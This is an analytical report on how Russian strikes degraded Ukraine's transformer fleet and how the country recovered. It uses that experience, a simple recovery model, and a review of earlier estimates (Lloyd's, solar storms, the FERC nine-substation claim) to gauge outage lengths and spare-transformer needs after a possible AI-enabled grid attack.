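In March 2024, Russia began a heavy campaign against power plants. S&P Global reported that DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, lost half its available generating capacity in one attack and expected repairs to the worst-damaged units to take nine to twelve months or more. Ukraine was now short of both electricity and the equipment to transmit it.

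The current campaign began in July 2025 and relies mainly on drones. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia massively shells energy sector over 60 times in 4 years* (2026) gives figures from DIXI Group, a Ukrainian research center. Russia used about 2,800 missiles and drones in mass attacks on the energy sector from 2022 to 2024, and 12,800 in 2025 and early 2026. With so many drones, it could also attack the smaller substations of regional power companies and railways.

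At the end of December 2025, the acting energy minister said that Russia had destroyed an average of 60 transformers in the past month, according to dev.ua's *If the strikes stopped now, it would take two months*. He did not give their size, but most were probably distribution transformers. Ukrenergo had only about 160 to 180 large transformers at the time, so 60 would have been at least a third of them, and other officials did not describe losses on that scale. The figure therefore does not belong in a count of lost autotransformers.

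### The winter of 2025 to 2026

On January 7 and 8, 2026, strikes on the transmission grid cut off all 377,000 customers in the Zaporizhzhia region and more than 800,000 around Dnipro, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian appeal for aid. Later that month the government declared an energy emergency. The grid had so little margin left that it could fail widely without a new attack. On January 31, two high-voltage lines shut down at the same time, and blackouts spread as far as Moldova. The energy minister blamed a technical malfunction, and the digital ministry ruled out a cyberattack.

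On February 7, Russia struck the substations that connect Ukraine's three operating nuclear plants to the grid. Vitaliy Zaichenko, who runs Ukrenergo, said all three plants had to reduce output, and the country lost half its nuclear generation (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia's worst attack on substations halves Ukraine's nuclear power output*). One reactor shut down completely. Nuclear plants supply a little over half of Ukraine's electricity, so the attack removed roughly a quarter of the total supply without damaging a reactor. The attack was also dangerous because a plant cut off from the grid depends on diesel generators to cool its reactors. Two days later, crews had repaired one of the substations.

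By the second week of March, the national power shortage had fallen from 5 or 6 gigawatts to 1, and Kyiv had no power cuts, according to Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* (2026). Warmer weather accounted for part of the improvement. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported that Russia had damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity since October and that companies had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts of it.

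The strikes intensified again in the autumn. An attack around October 1 hit two power plants and three transmission lines and left eastern Kyiv without electricity or water, the Ukrainian magazine *Focus* reported (Dunina, 2026). In mid-November, almost 700,000 families were without power, according to Mukhina (2026). Of these, 203,000 were in the Kyiv region, where repairs were taking four days.

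### Counting the large transformers

Ukrenergo's figures imply that it had at most about 190 working units (240 − 150 + 100) in spring 2025. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who ran the company from 2020 to 2024, later put the number in government-controlled territory at 160 to 180, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025). The two figures are reasonably consistent, given that strikes continued and some of the original 240 units may be in occupied territory.

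"Lost" probably includes transformers that crews could repair, and "restored" seems to cover both repairs and replacements. Mind.ua's *Ukrenergo has restored 56 transformer substations, with 7 more currently undergoing repairs* covers an earlier period, apparently in 2023. Only 42 substations were then known to be damaged, so the 56 are probably individual transformers. Most of the donated units arrived later, which suggests that repairs and existing stocks accounted for much of the early recovery.

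In October 2023, Ukraine planned to order 100 transformers, as the headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine to order 100 transformers to bolster energy infrastructure against Russia’s attacks* (2023) announced. Foreign donors and lenders have since financed or promised almost that many large ones:

| Source of funds | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 43 | Financed |
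| World Bank | About 21 | First arrived October 2024, about 20 more expected then |
| United States | 18 | Bought; two delivered by January 2024 |
| Japan, through UNDP | 7 | Received in 2024 |
| Japan and Sweden, through UNDP | 3 | Announced May 2025 |
| Japan's development agency | 3 | Delivered late 2025 |
| Total | About 95 | |

The two largest figures come from EBRD's *Strengthening Ukraine’s energy security* and Interfax's *Ukrenergo receives 1st transformer under RePoWER project from WB* (2024). The American total comes from UNN's *USAID has purchased 18 autotransformers for Ukraine*, and the figure of seven Japanese units comes from Ukrinform's *UNDP, Japan provide Ukraine with 7 autotransformers, 5 gas turbines*. The total is an upper estimate of what these programs delivered, because some transformers may still be on order and two funders may both count the same one. It excludes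 any transformers that Ukrenergo bought with its own money.

The last three Japanese autotransformers cost over $20 million, or nearly $7 million each, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Japan hands over 3 autotransformers worth more than $20 million to Ukrenergo* (2026). One that arrived in May 2026 cost $4.3 million. In January 2024, RBC-Ukraine reported that making and delivering an autotransformer took about a year. American buyers were then waiting more than two years on average for transformers, so Ukraine seems to have got its orders unusually quickly.

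Donated distribution equipment should be counted separately. In July 2026, the energy ministry was expecting another 165 transformers from its partners but did not give their sizes. By March, the hubs that distribute its equipment aid had received 114 shipments weighing 1,713 tonnes, an average of 15 tonnes each. One of the autotransformers destroyed in November 2022 weighed 250 tonnes, so the hubs handle mainly smaller equipment.

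### Living with less demand and less supply

Ukraine's grid had far more capacity than it needed. The country used about 300 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1991 and less than 100 billion in 2025. Kudrytskyi estimates that the transmission grid can carry two to three times present consumption. Euromaidan Press' *Why does Ukraine's grid survive missiles that would black out Europe?* (2025) also points to this Soviet overcapacity. Demand fell partly because of the war, as factories closed, people fled and Russia occupied territory. Zaichenko told RBC-Ukraine that consumption had dropped about 30 percent since the invasion, according to Kyiv Post.

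Rationing covered most of the remaining shortage. Operators publish schedules of power cuts when they can, but local damage sometimes makes that impossible. An attack on December 13, 2025, cut off power to 60 percent of the Odesa region. Crews reconnected most customers through improvised circuits that the head of the local network company said were "not described in textbooks". These circuits could not carry the full load, so operators disconnected customers when they saw an overload developing and reconnected them when demand fell. Ukrinform's *Full restoration of damaged substations in Odesa region* reported that the company expected to reconnect the last 48,000 customers soon but to need one to two years to restore the substations fully. By early 2026, DIXI Group regarded rationing as the normal way of running the national grid.

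Imports could cover only part of Ukraine's power shortages. Ukraine made an emergency connection to the European grid in March 2022, and its import capacity had risen to 2.45 gigawatts by March 2026. Even when fully used, that capacity covers less than half of a shortage of 5 or 6 gigawatts. The imported power also arrives in the west, and the damaged grid could not always carry it east. Zaichenko said that using all the import capacity at such times would have meant shutting down a nuclear reactor.

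Companies added small generators near customers, including about 900 megawatts of capacity between October 2025 and March 2026. They don't need transmission lines or large transformers, but Zaichenko warned in November 2025 that they could not yet make up for the lost power plants.

### Stored, borrowed and second-hand equipment

Ukrenergo exhausted its stock in 2022 and spent much of its foreign aid on rebuilding it. By June 2025, its crews could bring an autotransformer from another region and install it in three weeks, according to 112.ua. That matches the lower end of the US Department of Energy's estimate for a well-prepared owner. The company also restored four 750 kV substations in 13 days after a single attack. If installing one autotransformer takes three weeks, the attack probably damaged other equipment at those sites.

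Accounts conflict on how much spare equipment Ukraine had in the fourth winter. Zaichenko described large reserves of spare parts in November 2025, while *There is no necessary amount of equipment in world* (2025), from the news site Censor.NET, reports that repairs in 2024 had nearly emptied energy companies' stores. Both could be right, because Zaichenko was speaking about the transmission grid, whereas power plants and regional networks had suffered most of the recent damage and have separate stores. In February 2026, southern regions were still short of 110 kV transformers, according to Media Center Ukraine's *In the southern regions of Ukraine, there is a shortage of equipment* (2026). The power shortage also made it harder for Ukrainian factories to produce new equipment. One regional utility began making its own transformers.

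Companies took parts from other power plants and searched Europe for used transformers. The main difficulty with foreign units is voltage. Ukraine's transmission grid runs mostly at 750, 330 and 220 kV, while most of continental Europe uses 400 and 220 kV. A 400 kV winding is rated 21 percent above 330 kV, about twice the adjustment a tap changer usually allows. Of the 33 autotransformers on the autumn 2022 list, counting each single-phase unit separately, 27 were for 750 or 330 kV. Western European utilities could have offered direct matches for at most the other six, and only if their units had the right lower voltage and impedance.

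The Baltic states and Moldova inherited the 330 kV standard from the Soviet Union, so their retired transformers are more likely to fit Ukraine's grid, but their own grids are small. Second-hand equipment is more useful in local networks, because 110 kV is common on both sides of Ukraine's border. For the highest voltages, Ukraine has depended mostly on its own stock and new orders.

### Sandbags, concrete and bunkers

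In 2023, the government defined three levels of physical protection. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by Business Censor, describes them and draws on the findings of a parliamentary commission. The dollar costs here use an exchange rate of 42 hryvnias to the dollar.

| Level | Structure | Designed to stop | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and filled wire cages | Fragments | Not published |
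| II | Concrete around one autotransformer | Drones | $3 million from Ukrenergo, $5 million to $12 million from the Restoration Agency |
| III | Large permanent structure | Direct hits by individual missiles | $100 million per substation |

Ukrenergo was responsible for 63 substations and the Restoration Agency, a state construction body, for 22. The commission found that Ukrenergo paid roughly market prices for Level II shelters, while the agency paid three to four times as much. At the agency's prices, a shelter can cost more than the transformer inside it. In RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026), the energy minister says a shelter costs less than $3 million, which fits Ukrenergo's contracts but not the agency's.

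A $3 million shelter around a $7 million transformer pays for itself if it has at least a 43 percent chance of preventing the transformer's loss, without counting the year it takes to get a replacement. Such shelters were a good investment in Ukraine, but they rarely would be for a utility in a country at peace.

The agency signed Level III contracts worth about 98 billion hryvnias, but the government halted most of the work in 2024 because foreign partners would not pay for an untested design. As of October 2025, the agency had not finished any of the structures. At least 16 billion of the nearly 28 billion hryvnias it spent on protection from 2023 to 2025 went to Level III.

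Ukrenergo has since begun what it calls "Level II-plus", which adds underground bunkers for control rooms and relays. By February 2026, it had also put one whole substation in an underground concrete bunker and started on a second, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* (2026). Each costs tens of millions of dollars.

### How many shelters there are and how well they work

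Officials have given very different figures for the share of transformers under concrete, largely because they count different things.

| Date | Source of the claim | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Parliamentary commission | 69 sheltered and connected, 50 in progress | Autotransformers at Ukrenergo substations |
| November 2025 | Kudrytskyi | More than 70 of 160 to 180 | Ukrenergo's large transformers |
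| November 2025 | Zaichenko | About half | Ukrenergo's transformer equipment |
| January 2026 | Energy minister | "Virtually all" | Substations |
| November 2026 | Mukhina | A third | Ukraine's transformers |

Kudrytskyi's numbers put the share at about 41 percent, and the commission's put it at 58 percent of the transformers that were due to get a shelter. "About half" is between the two. The minister was counting substations, and a substation with three transformers may have a shelter for only one. Mukhina's lower figure may include transformers owned by power plants and regional companies, which started building shelters later. Interfax-Ukraine also reports Kudrytskyi as saying that about 80 percent were protected before he left in September 2024. He probably meant that 80 percent of the present shelters were built by then, since otherwise the share would have halved in a year.

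Zaichenko had promised to shelter the remaining key transformers by mid-2026, but the work has probably fallen behind. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* reports that in August Ukrenergo still needed about $100 million to protect roughly 100 key pieces of 750 kV equipment.

The claims about losses are easier to reconcile. In January 2026, the head of the Restoration Agency said that strikes had not destroyed any transformers at its 22 protected substations, despite up to 12 direct drone hits in a day, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations* (2026). Three months earlier, the commission had reported that one of the agency's 25 sheltered autotransformers was later destroyed. It also knew of one transformer, which may well be the same one, that was destroyed when a missile broke through a finished Level II shelter.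 Level II shelters are not designed to stop a direct missile hit, so both accounts are correct if the agency's head meant only drone attacks.

Only one of about 70 sheltered units is known to have been lost, which is a very good record, although nobody has published how many of the shelters took a direct hit. Sites with unfinished shelters did much worse, and Ukraine lost several transformers at them in late 2024. In autumn 2025, drones disabled a transformer worth about $7 million that was protected only by sand-filled cages, according to a member of parliament quoted in Komersant.ua's *Kucherenko hinted at the involvement of Ukrenergo’s ex-management* (2025).

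Two months before the regional blackouts of January 2026, Kudrytskyi argued that the sheltered transformers alone could carry all or nearly all of Ukraine's winter consumption. If 41 percent of the fleet is sheltered and the whole fleet can carry two to three times consumption, the sheltered part can carry 82 to 123 percent of consumption. The arithmetic works nationally, but the sheltered units can carry that load only if they are where customers need them and everything around them still works.

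### The turn to switches and relays

By November 2026, Russia had changed its tactics in response to the shelters. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, said the autotransformers are now fairly well protected, so Russia tries to damage as much of the surrounding equipment as it can, including breakers, relays and instrument transformers (Zhuravlov 2026, in the Ukrainian business publication *DSnews*). Strikes now spread damage over whole switchyards to make repairs take longer.

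According to Yuryk, crews can fix much of the damage from an ordinary strike in two or three hours if no second strike follows, but repairs after one of these wider attacks take a very long time. Crews must find and replace many broken parts, then test the yard as a whole. Air raid alerts add to the delay. They lasted an average of 13.5 hours a day in the Chernihiv region in January 2026. If crews must shelter during every alert, 48 hours of work takes more than four and a half days.

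Yuryk named two bottlenecks. Few factories make high-voltage equipment, so orders take a long time, and Ukraine lacks contractors who can build protection and restore damaged sites. More than €1 billion in donations since 2022, and still more in loans, has not removed either one.

His account comes from one company, which has an interest in showing that its shelters work and that it needs more equipment. But it fits the damage reported since January, and an owner who protects only the most expensive item in a yard should expect this result. The shelters still helped, because breakers are easier to borrow or bypass than transformers, so Russia has to damage many more items to keep a substation out of service for as long.

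### What carries over to a cyberattack

Ukraine lost well over half of its original transformers but did not have a nationwide blackout lasting months. This is strong evidence that an outage can be much shorter than the wait for new transformers. Spare capacity, stored equipment and crews who have practiced moving it would help just as much after an AI-enabled attack.

The United States would not have the low demand that helped Ukraine keep its grid running. If a damaged grid can meet 75 percent of demand after demand has fallen by 30 percent, it could meet only about 53 percent of demand at the original level. American demand is growing, and few utilities have a transmission grid built for two or three times their load.

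Ukraine also lost its transformers over several years. It restored about 100 between October 2022 and spring 2025, or a little over three a month. At that pace, replacing 150 transformers lost in a single night would take almost four years. A country at peace might work faster because its crews and replacement transformers wouldn't be under attack, but it would have had no time between losses to build up stocks and experience.

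Repeated strikes have made recovery in Ukraine slower than after most other disasters. A cyberattacker can also strike again, but only while a way into the network remains open. Before relying on remote control, owners therefore have to find and close that way in, which took investigators in Poland more than three months.

Because it was at war, Ukraine had powers and help that other countries might lack. Its parliament exempted repair equipment from value-added tax, customers tolerated four winters of rationing, and about thirty countries sent equipment. If a cyberattack hit many countries at once, fewer would be able to donate equipment.

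The concrete shelters would be useless against a cyberattack, because they can't block commands sent over a network. Ukraine's recent switchyard repairs are a better guide to recovering from a cyberattack than the loss of its autotransformers, because they include replacing many relays. But these repairs are harder than recovery from a cyberattack would be, since a missile also cuts the cables and smashes the cabinets.

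## Estimating how long an outage would last

The lead time for a new transformer equals the length of the outage only for customers who depend on a destroyed transformer that has no compatible spare and that operators cannot route power around. For everyone else, the length of the outage depends on how many transformers the network can do without, how many spares fit, and how quickly crews can install them. Many warnings about the grid nevertheless present the lead time as the length of the blackout.

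### A simple recovery model

A planner can start with the number of transformers an attack has destroyed and subtract those the network can do without, because operators can reroute power or load the surviving units more heavily. The remainder, N, need replacing. Compatible spares, S, fill some of the gaps as fast as crews can install them, and the other gaps stay open until new transformers arrive after L weeks. The total absence is then

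transformer-weeks = (sum of the weeks in which the spares enter service) + (N − S) × L

where one transformer-week is one needed transformer missing for one week.

Suppose an attack destroys 24 transformers in a region that can do without 6 of them, so it must replace 18. It has 10 spares that fit, and crews install two a week from week 4 to week 8. The other eight must be bought new and take 128 weeks, the average wait for power transformers in mid-2025. If each week without a needed transformer counts as one transformer-week, the wait for the spares adds up to 60 transformer-weeks and the wait for the new units to 1,024, for a total of 1,084.

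Changing one assumption at a time shows which bottleneck matters most:

| Change | Transformer-weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 1,084 |
| Crews install four spares a week instead of two | 1,072 |
| New transformers take 64 weeks | 572 |
| The network can do without four more transformers | 572 |
| The region has eight more compatible spares | 144 |
| Four of the ten spares turn out not to fit | 1,566 |
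| New transformers take four years | 1,724 |

Each extra spare saves about 118 transformer-weeks, because it replaces a transformer in weeks 9 to 12 that would otherwise be missing until week 128. Faster installation saves only 12 transformer-weeks in total, since the crews install all ten spares in five weeks anyway. It saves more when there are more spares to install. With 18 spares, doubling the installation rate cuts the total from 144 transformer-weeks to 104, more than a quarter. A region with few spares therefore gains little from hiring more crews, but one with many spares and a single rail car may gain a lot from a second car.

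The size of the attack has an even stronger effect:

| Destroyed | Needed | Waiting for a factory | Transformer-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 16 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 24 | 18 | 8 | 1,084 |
| 48 | 42 | 32 | 4,156 |

The region's safety margin and spares cover the first 16 transformer losses. Each further loss adds 128 transformer-weeks of absence, so an attack that takes out 24 transformers causes 36 times as much absence as one that takes out 12.

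The model could underestimate the length of the outage because it treats the ten spares as interchangeable, leaves out missing breakers and relays, and assumes that factories deliver 32 transformers as quickly as eight. It could also overestimate the length because it assumes that no owner gets an emergency production slot and that nobody builds a way around the gap within two and a half years.

### From missing transformers to hours without power

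A total of 1,084 transformer-weeks could mean a few hours without power for each customer or more than two years for some. Suppose the eight missing transformers leave the region able to meet 90 percent of its peak demand, and demand exceeds that level for 200 hours a year. The region would be short of power for about 490 hours over 128 weeks. If operators disconnected an average of 5 percent of customers during those hours and rotated the cuts evenly, each customer would be without power for about 25 hours.

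Now suppose one of the eight was the only supply to a town. Without a temporary line or a mobile substation, its residents would be without grid power for more than 21,000 hours. The transformer-weeks are the same in both cases.

Blackouts can also happen without the loss of any large transformers. Spain and Portugal lost all electricity supply in April 2025, with no known losses of large transformers.

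The Department of Energy expects interruptions to be far shorter than the lead times for new transformers. Operators can usually reconnect customers by other routes, ration the remaining supply and install spares, so a new transformer often mainly restores the safety margin by the time it arrives. At North Hyde, customers waited hours for power, although the owner expected a new transformer to take most of a year. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) puts restoration at weeks or months even after an earthquake that destroys key equipment.

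This expectation is weaker for attacks on many sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (July 2015) notes that planners generally prepare for losing one high-voltage substation, and that losing several at once could overload the secondary lines. Rolling blackouts, rerouting and portable transformers would probably restore limited service, but the network would remain prone to further collapses, as Ukraine's was in January 2026.

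A 1990 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quoted in the same report, concluded that losing four or more transmission substations would leave large parts of the United States without power for a long time. Ukraine's experience suggests that this was too pessimistic as a general rule, since the first winter's shortages ended within months even though strikes had hit nearly half of the country's substations. But Ukraine's grid had spare capacity, and crews could repair much of the damage.

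### Lloyd's and the 50 generators

*Business Blackout* (2015), produced by the London insurance market Lloyd's with the University of Cambridge, is the best-known estimate of what a cyberattack on the American grid would cost. In its main scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators in the Northeast, and 93 million people lose power. Half the affected area has power again after three days and 90 percent after two weeks. In the most extreme version, the software damages 100 generators, and restoring power to 90 percent of the area takes four weeks. Repairs are complete after about a year. The cost to the American economy over five years ranges from $243 billion to just over $1 trillion.

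The outage is much shorter than the repairs, which is the right general pattern, but the researchers estimated its length from past outages rather than from a count of spares. The technical appendix, *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), analyzes 1,102 American outages from 2002 to 2014. The longest lasted 23 days, and the appendix estimates that a once-in-200-years outage would last 37 days. Most of the ten longest came from storms, a wildfire or fuel shortages. After a storm, crews mainly replace poles and wires, which utilities keep in stock. An outage prolonged by a two-year wait for a transformer is unlikely to appear in such data, so the analysis cannot rule one out.

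Some of the data is also wrong. According to one entry, a thunderstorm in July 2012 cut off 330,000 megawatts in a single region, but that region and its neighbor had a combined peak demand of only 194,000 megawatts in July 2014. Such errors distort estimates of how large outages get more than estimates of how long they last.

In the scenario, parts of New York stay dark for two weeks because owners will not reconnect undamaged plants until they know what ruined the others. The loss of the 50 generators does not by itself explain an outage that long. The researchers calculated that the region would have to lose more than 18,000 megawatts before an outage began. If the 50 generators added up to about that much, the rest could still meet roughly 91 percent of peak demand, and all demand on most days. The owners' caution is believable, and it would apply equally to transformers. After an AI-enabled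 attack, a quick and trustworthy diagnosis could shorten the outage more than a quick repair.

Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report on the insurance implications* calls the technical side of the imagined attack "too flawed to be used". Lloyd's presented the scenario as a stress test for insurers and considered it unlikely. The scenario is therefore poor evidence that software could destroy 50 generators. It is more useful as an account of what might follow if that happened, but it has little bearing on an attack that destroys transmission transformers, because power plants can make up for one another's lost output only while the network can carry the power.

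### The dispute over solar storms

A large eruption on the sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive slowly varying currents through long power lines. These currents enter transformers through their ground connections and push the core beyond its magnetic limit during half of each AC cycle. The magnetic field then spreads outside the core and heats the windings and other metal parts. Affected transformers also lower the voltage of the surrounding grid. A storm may therefore black out the grid, destroy some transformers, or do both.

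In March 1989, a geomagnetic storm collapsed Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost power for about nine hours, but some of the damaged equipment was out of service for many months. The same storm damaged transformers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant was shut for six weeks, and replacement energy cost about $400,000 a day (Oughton 2021, *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather*). It might have stayed closed for up to a year if replacement transformers had not happened to be available.

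Oughton's review includes five studies that estimate how long it would take to restore power after a hypothetical storm. They are by Barnes and Dyke (1990), the engineer John Kappenman (2008), a consultancy working for Lloyd's (2013), Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues (2014), and Oughton's own team (2017).

| Study | Damage or blackout assumed | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Dyke | Northeast blacked out, four single-phase transformers damaged | 2 days |
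| Kappenman | More than 300 of the highest-voltage transformers destroyed | 4 to 10 years |
| Lloyd's consultancy | 20 to 40 million people cut off by overheated transformers | 16 days to 2 years |
| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues | Supply lost across the storm zone | 5 months to 1 year |
| Oughton's team | 8 to 66 percent of Americans cut off | 1 day |

The longest time in the table is 3,650 times the shortest, mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about damage and restoration. Barnes and Dyke separated the time to restore power from the time to replace transformers. They assumed that customers would have power again within 48 hours but that the two nuclear plants would wait 12 months for new transformers. The blackout accounted for 79 to 89 percent of the cost, and the year of replacement power accounted for most of the rest.

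In Kappenman's worst case, 130 million people would lose power for years. The Department of Homeland Security asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to assess this scenario. JASON reported in 2011 that it was "not convinced". It could not check Kappenman's data and algorithms because they were proprietary, and he had extrapolated from small samples of transformers. Grids in Quebec and Finland had also carried strong currents from geomagnetic storms without catastrophic damage.

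His estimate of the recovery time is doubtful even if his damage estimate is right. The United States had about 2,100 transformers of 345 kV and above in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, so losing 300 would leave six out of seven. At the 2019 rate, the country buys 300 large transformers in less than five months. Few factories can build for the highest voltages, which could stretch the wait to several years, but ten years is hard to justify. Most of the 130 million people would also get some power long before then, unless one region lost almost all of its large transformers.

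Newer models estimate the damage more carefully but include little about recovery. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) estimates that a storm expected once in 250 years would leave about 5.7 million Americans without power and cost $2.04 billion a day. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a later national estimate of 5.1 million people and $1.81 billion a day. Both estimates count only overheated transformers and leave out voltage collapse, so many more people would probably lose power on the first day. Neither estimate depends on how long the outage lasts. At $1.81 billion a day, the total cost would be under $2 billion if operators restored supply in a day and about $660 billion if everyone waited a year.

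In their study of Virginia, Verma and colleagues assume that replacing a transformer takes 365 days when they calculate the benefit of protecting it. This is less than half the average wait in mid-2025, so it makes their estimated losses too low. They also assign each resident to the nearest substation and do not model restoration, so nobody in the model gets power back by another route. That makes the estimated losses too high, but nobody knows whether this error is larger than the first.

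### The ALLFED model

Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), allow for spares in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*. Their model estimates how hot the transformers at each substation would get and what share would fail. It assumes that if more than 33 percent fail, everyone living nearest to that substation loses power for months or years, and that otherwise nobody does. The threshold comes from the custom of buying one spare single-phase transformer for each bank of three.

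In the model, a storm expected once in 10,000 years cuts off power to 7.4 million Europeans and 4.1 million North Americans, about 1 percent of each population. The North American number is lower than the estimates above for a much milder storm in the United States alone, probably in part because the model allows for spares.

A uniform 33 percent happens to be close to the national stock implied by the Department of Energy's 116 percent figure, about one spare for every three transformers in the highest voltage tier. But the model in effect gives every substation its own matching spares, when in reality one substation may have two and the next none. Sharing would help some of the substations above the threshold, while spares that don't fit would leave some below it without enough transformers. The sharp cutoff also leaves out rationing. A substation that has lost 40 percent of its transformers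 and has no spares could still supply most of its customers for much of the year.

The storm itself is highly uncertain, because the researchers extrapolated from 37 years of measurements at one station in California. They disclose that journal reviewers found flaws requiring a major revision, which ALLFED could not afford to make, and that estimates for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The power figures also seem to contain an error. The paper gives a loss of 56 gigawatts for the 4.1 million North Americans, or almost 14 kilowatts each, about ten times what an average American uses even with industry included.

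The result is best read as a rough argument against the most extreme claims. Even with a very rare storm and no rerouting, about 99 percent of people were outside the areas where overheating alone caused long-term loss. The model excludes cascading failures, so it does not estimate how many people would lose power for hours or days.

An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would threaten both electronics and transformers. Its earliest part can disable electronics, including relays, over a wide area. Its last part drives currents through long lines much as a solar storm does, but for minutes instead of hours or days. Because transformers take time to heat up, a pulse needs to drive a much stronger current than a solar storm to ruin the same transformer. In the formula Rivers and colleagues use, a steady current that lasts t minutes produces a share 1 − exp(−t/τ)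 of the temperature rise it would eventually cause. If τ is ten minutes, a two-minute current produces 18 percent of that rise and an hour-long one almost all of it. Recovery would probably begin with thousands of relays, as it would after a wide cyberattack, and take longer wherever transformers had also failed.

### The nine-substation claim

In March 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an analysis by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Saboteurs could black out the whole country for months by disabling as few as nine of its 55,000 substations, according to WGBH's summary of the story, *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014), and people still quote the figure of nine.

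The *Journal*'s article gave more than one estimate of how long the blackout would last. In the passages reproduced in KnowBe4's *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*, the analysis points to weeks or months. An internal FERC memo, which considered the destruction of a transformer manufacturer as well as the nine substations, warned that "the entire United States grid would be down for at least 18 months".

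The 18-month estimate appears to be the lead time for a replacement transformer, applied to the whole country. Nine substations with three large transformers each would have 27 in total. If all 27 were needed and only ten spares fit, installed at the same rate as before, the model gives 2,236 transformer-weeks. That is a serious loss for the areas around those substations, but about 99 percent of the country's largest transformers would still work, and operators could restart the grid around the missing ones. Losing one manufacturer would not change this much, since the United States imports about four-fifths of its large transformers.

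Energy Department officials rejected the claim on similar grounds. E&E News' *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid* reports that they told the department's inspector general the analysis rested on "highly unlikely assumptions", and that losing the substations would break the grid into "islands of power" without a total loss. FERC officials called their own analysis hypothetical. An island can still have shortages if it contains too few power plants, but it gives operators a place to start restoring power.

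Outsiders cannot check either side, because both the simulations and the officials' reasons for doubting them remain secret. The DOE Inspector General's inquiry (2015) concerned how sensitive information had reached the press. Losing nine well-connected substations on a day of very high demand could plausibly start a blackout over a large part of the country, but the public evidence gives no good reason to think that such a blackout would last 18 months everywhere.

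### When an attack would cause days, months or years of disruption

None of these scenarios combines a count of destroyed transformers with spares that fit, a limited installation rate and a network that can reroute power. Putting those pieces together gives a rough guide to an AI-enabled attack:

| Likely disruption | Damage | What holds up recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Breakers opened, equipment intact | Restarting the grid and checking its controls |
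| Weeks | Controls disabled at many sites, or owners unsure what is safe to energize | Technicians and diagnosis |
| Months | More transformers destroyed than the network can do without, but enough spares that fit | Route clearance, rail cars and crews |
| Years | More destroyed than the safety margin and the spares can cover | Factory slots, core steel and bushings |

The times apply to the affected area, and the longer ones mostly describe periods of rationed power. Even in the last case, a total loss of power for years would be likely only where electricity had no other route to customers and nobody could build one.

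AI could affect how many transformers an attacker reaches and perhaps the chance of destroying each, but it has little effect on the waits in the last two rows. How much worse the outcome gets depends on whether losses exceed the available spares, which happens in the invented region at the 17th destroyed transformer. If an attacker reaches 100 transformers and has a separate 2 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of losing at least 17 is practically zero. At 20 percent each, it is about 81 percent. An AI that only helped attackers reach more sites might therefore cause many short outages and no long one. If it also made destruction much more likely, it could cause years of shortages.

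If all 100 sites shared a flaw that let the attacker destroy every transformer at once, the time without transformers would total 10,812 transformer-weeks, about ten times as much as in the main example. A utility that wants to avoid years of disruption should therefore worry more about a single weakness that could ruin many transformers at once than about the typical attack.

Repeated attacks could also prolong an outage that would otherwise last days. If crews restore 20 substations a day and an attacker who still has access disables 20 more each day, the number out of service does not fall.

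## Deciding how many spares to hold and who pays

The number of compatible spares that exist before an attack largely determines whether it causes months or years of shortages. A large power transformer now costs roughly $7 million, and a spare may stand unused for decades. Planners can calculate fairly precisely how many spares they need for ordinary failures, but they have no comparable method for attacks. The people who would have to buy a larger reserve are also rarely the ones who would benefit most from it.

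### Enough spares for ordinary failures

Suppose a fleet has 200 interchangeable transformers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average, one fails each year. If the owner orders a replacement after every failure and waits 2.5 years for it, an average of 2.5 replacements will be on order at any time. The reserve has to be large enough to cover those missing transformers, plus extra for periods when more fail than average.

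If the transformers fail independently, the chance of exactly k failures during one lead time is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where m is the expected number, here 2.5. Adding up the chances of zero to six failures gives the chance that six spares are enough.

| Spares | Chance they are enough, one-year lead time | Chance they are enough, 2.5-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 percent | 54 percent |
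| 3 | 98 percent | 76 percent |
| 4 | 99.6 percent | 89 percent |
| 5 | 99.9 percent | 96 percent |
| 6 | Over 99.9 percent | 98.6 percent |

An owner of 200 transformers who wants at least a 98 percent chance of having enough spares needs three with a one-year lead time and six with a 2.5-year lead time, even though the transformers fail no more often. GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) reports that one large utility's lead times grew from 12–18 months to 18–36 months. An increase from 18 to 36 months would raise the number of spares this fleet needs from four to seven.

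The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. If 1 percent of the transformers fail each year, the owner needs ten spares. If the 200 transformers fall into ten groups of 20, and a spare for one group cannot serve another, each group needs two spares, or 20 in all.

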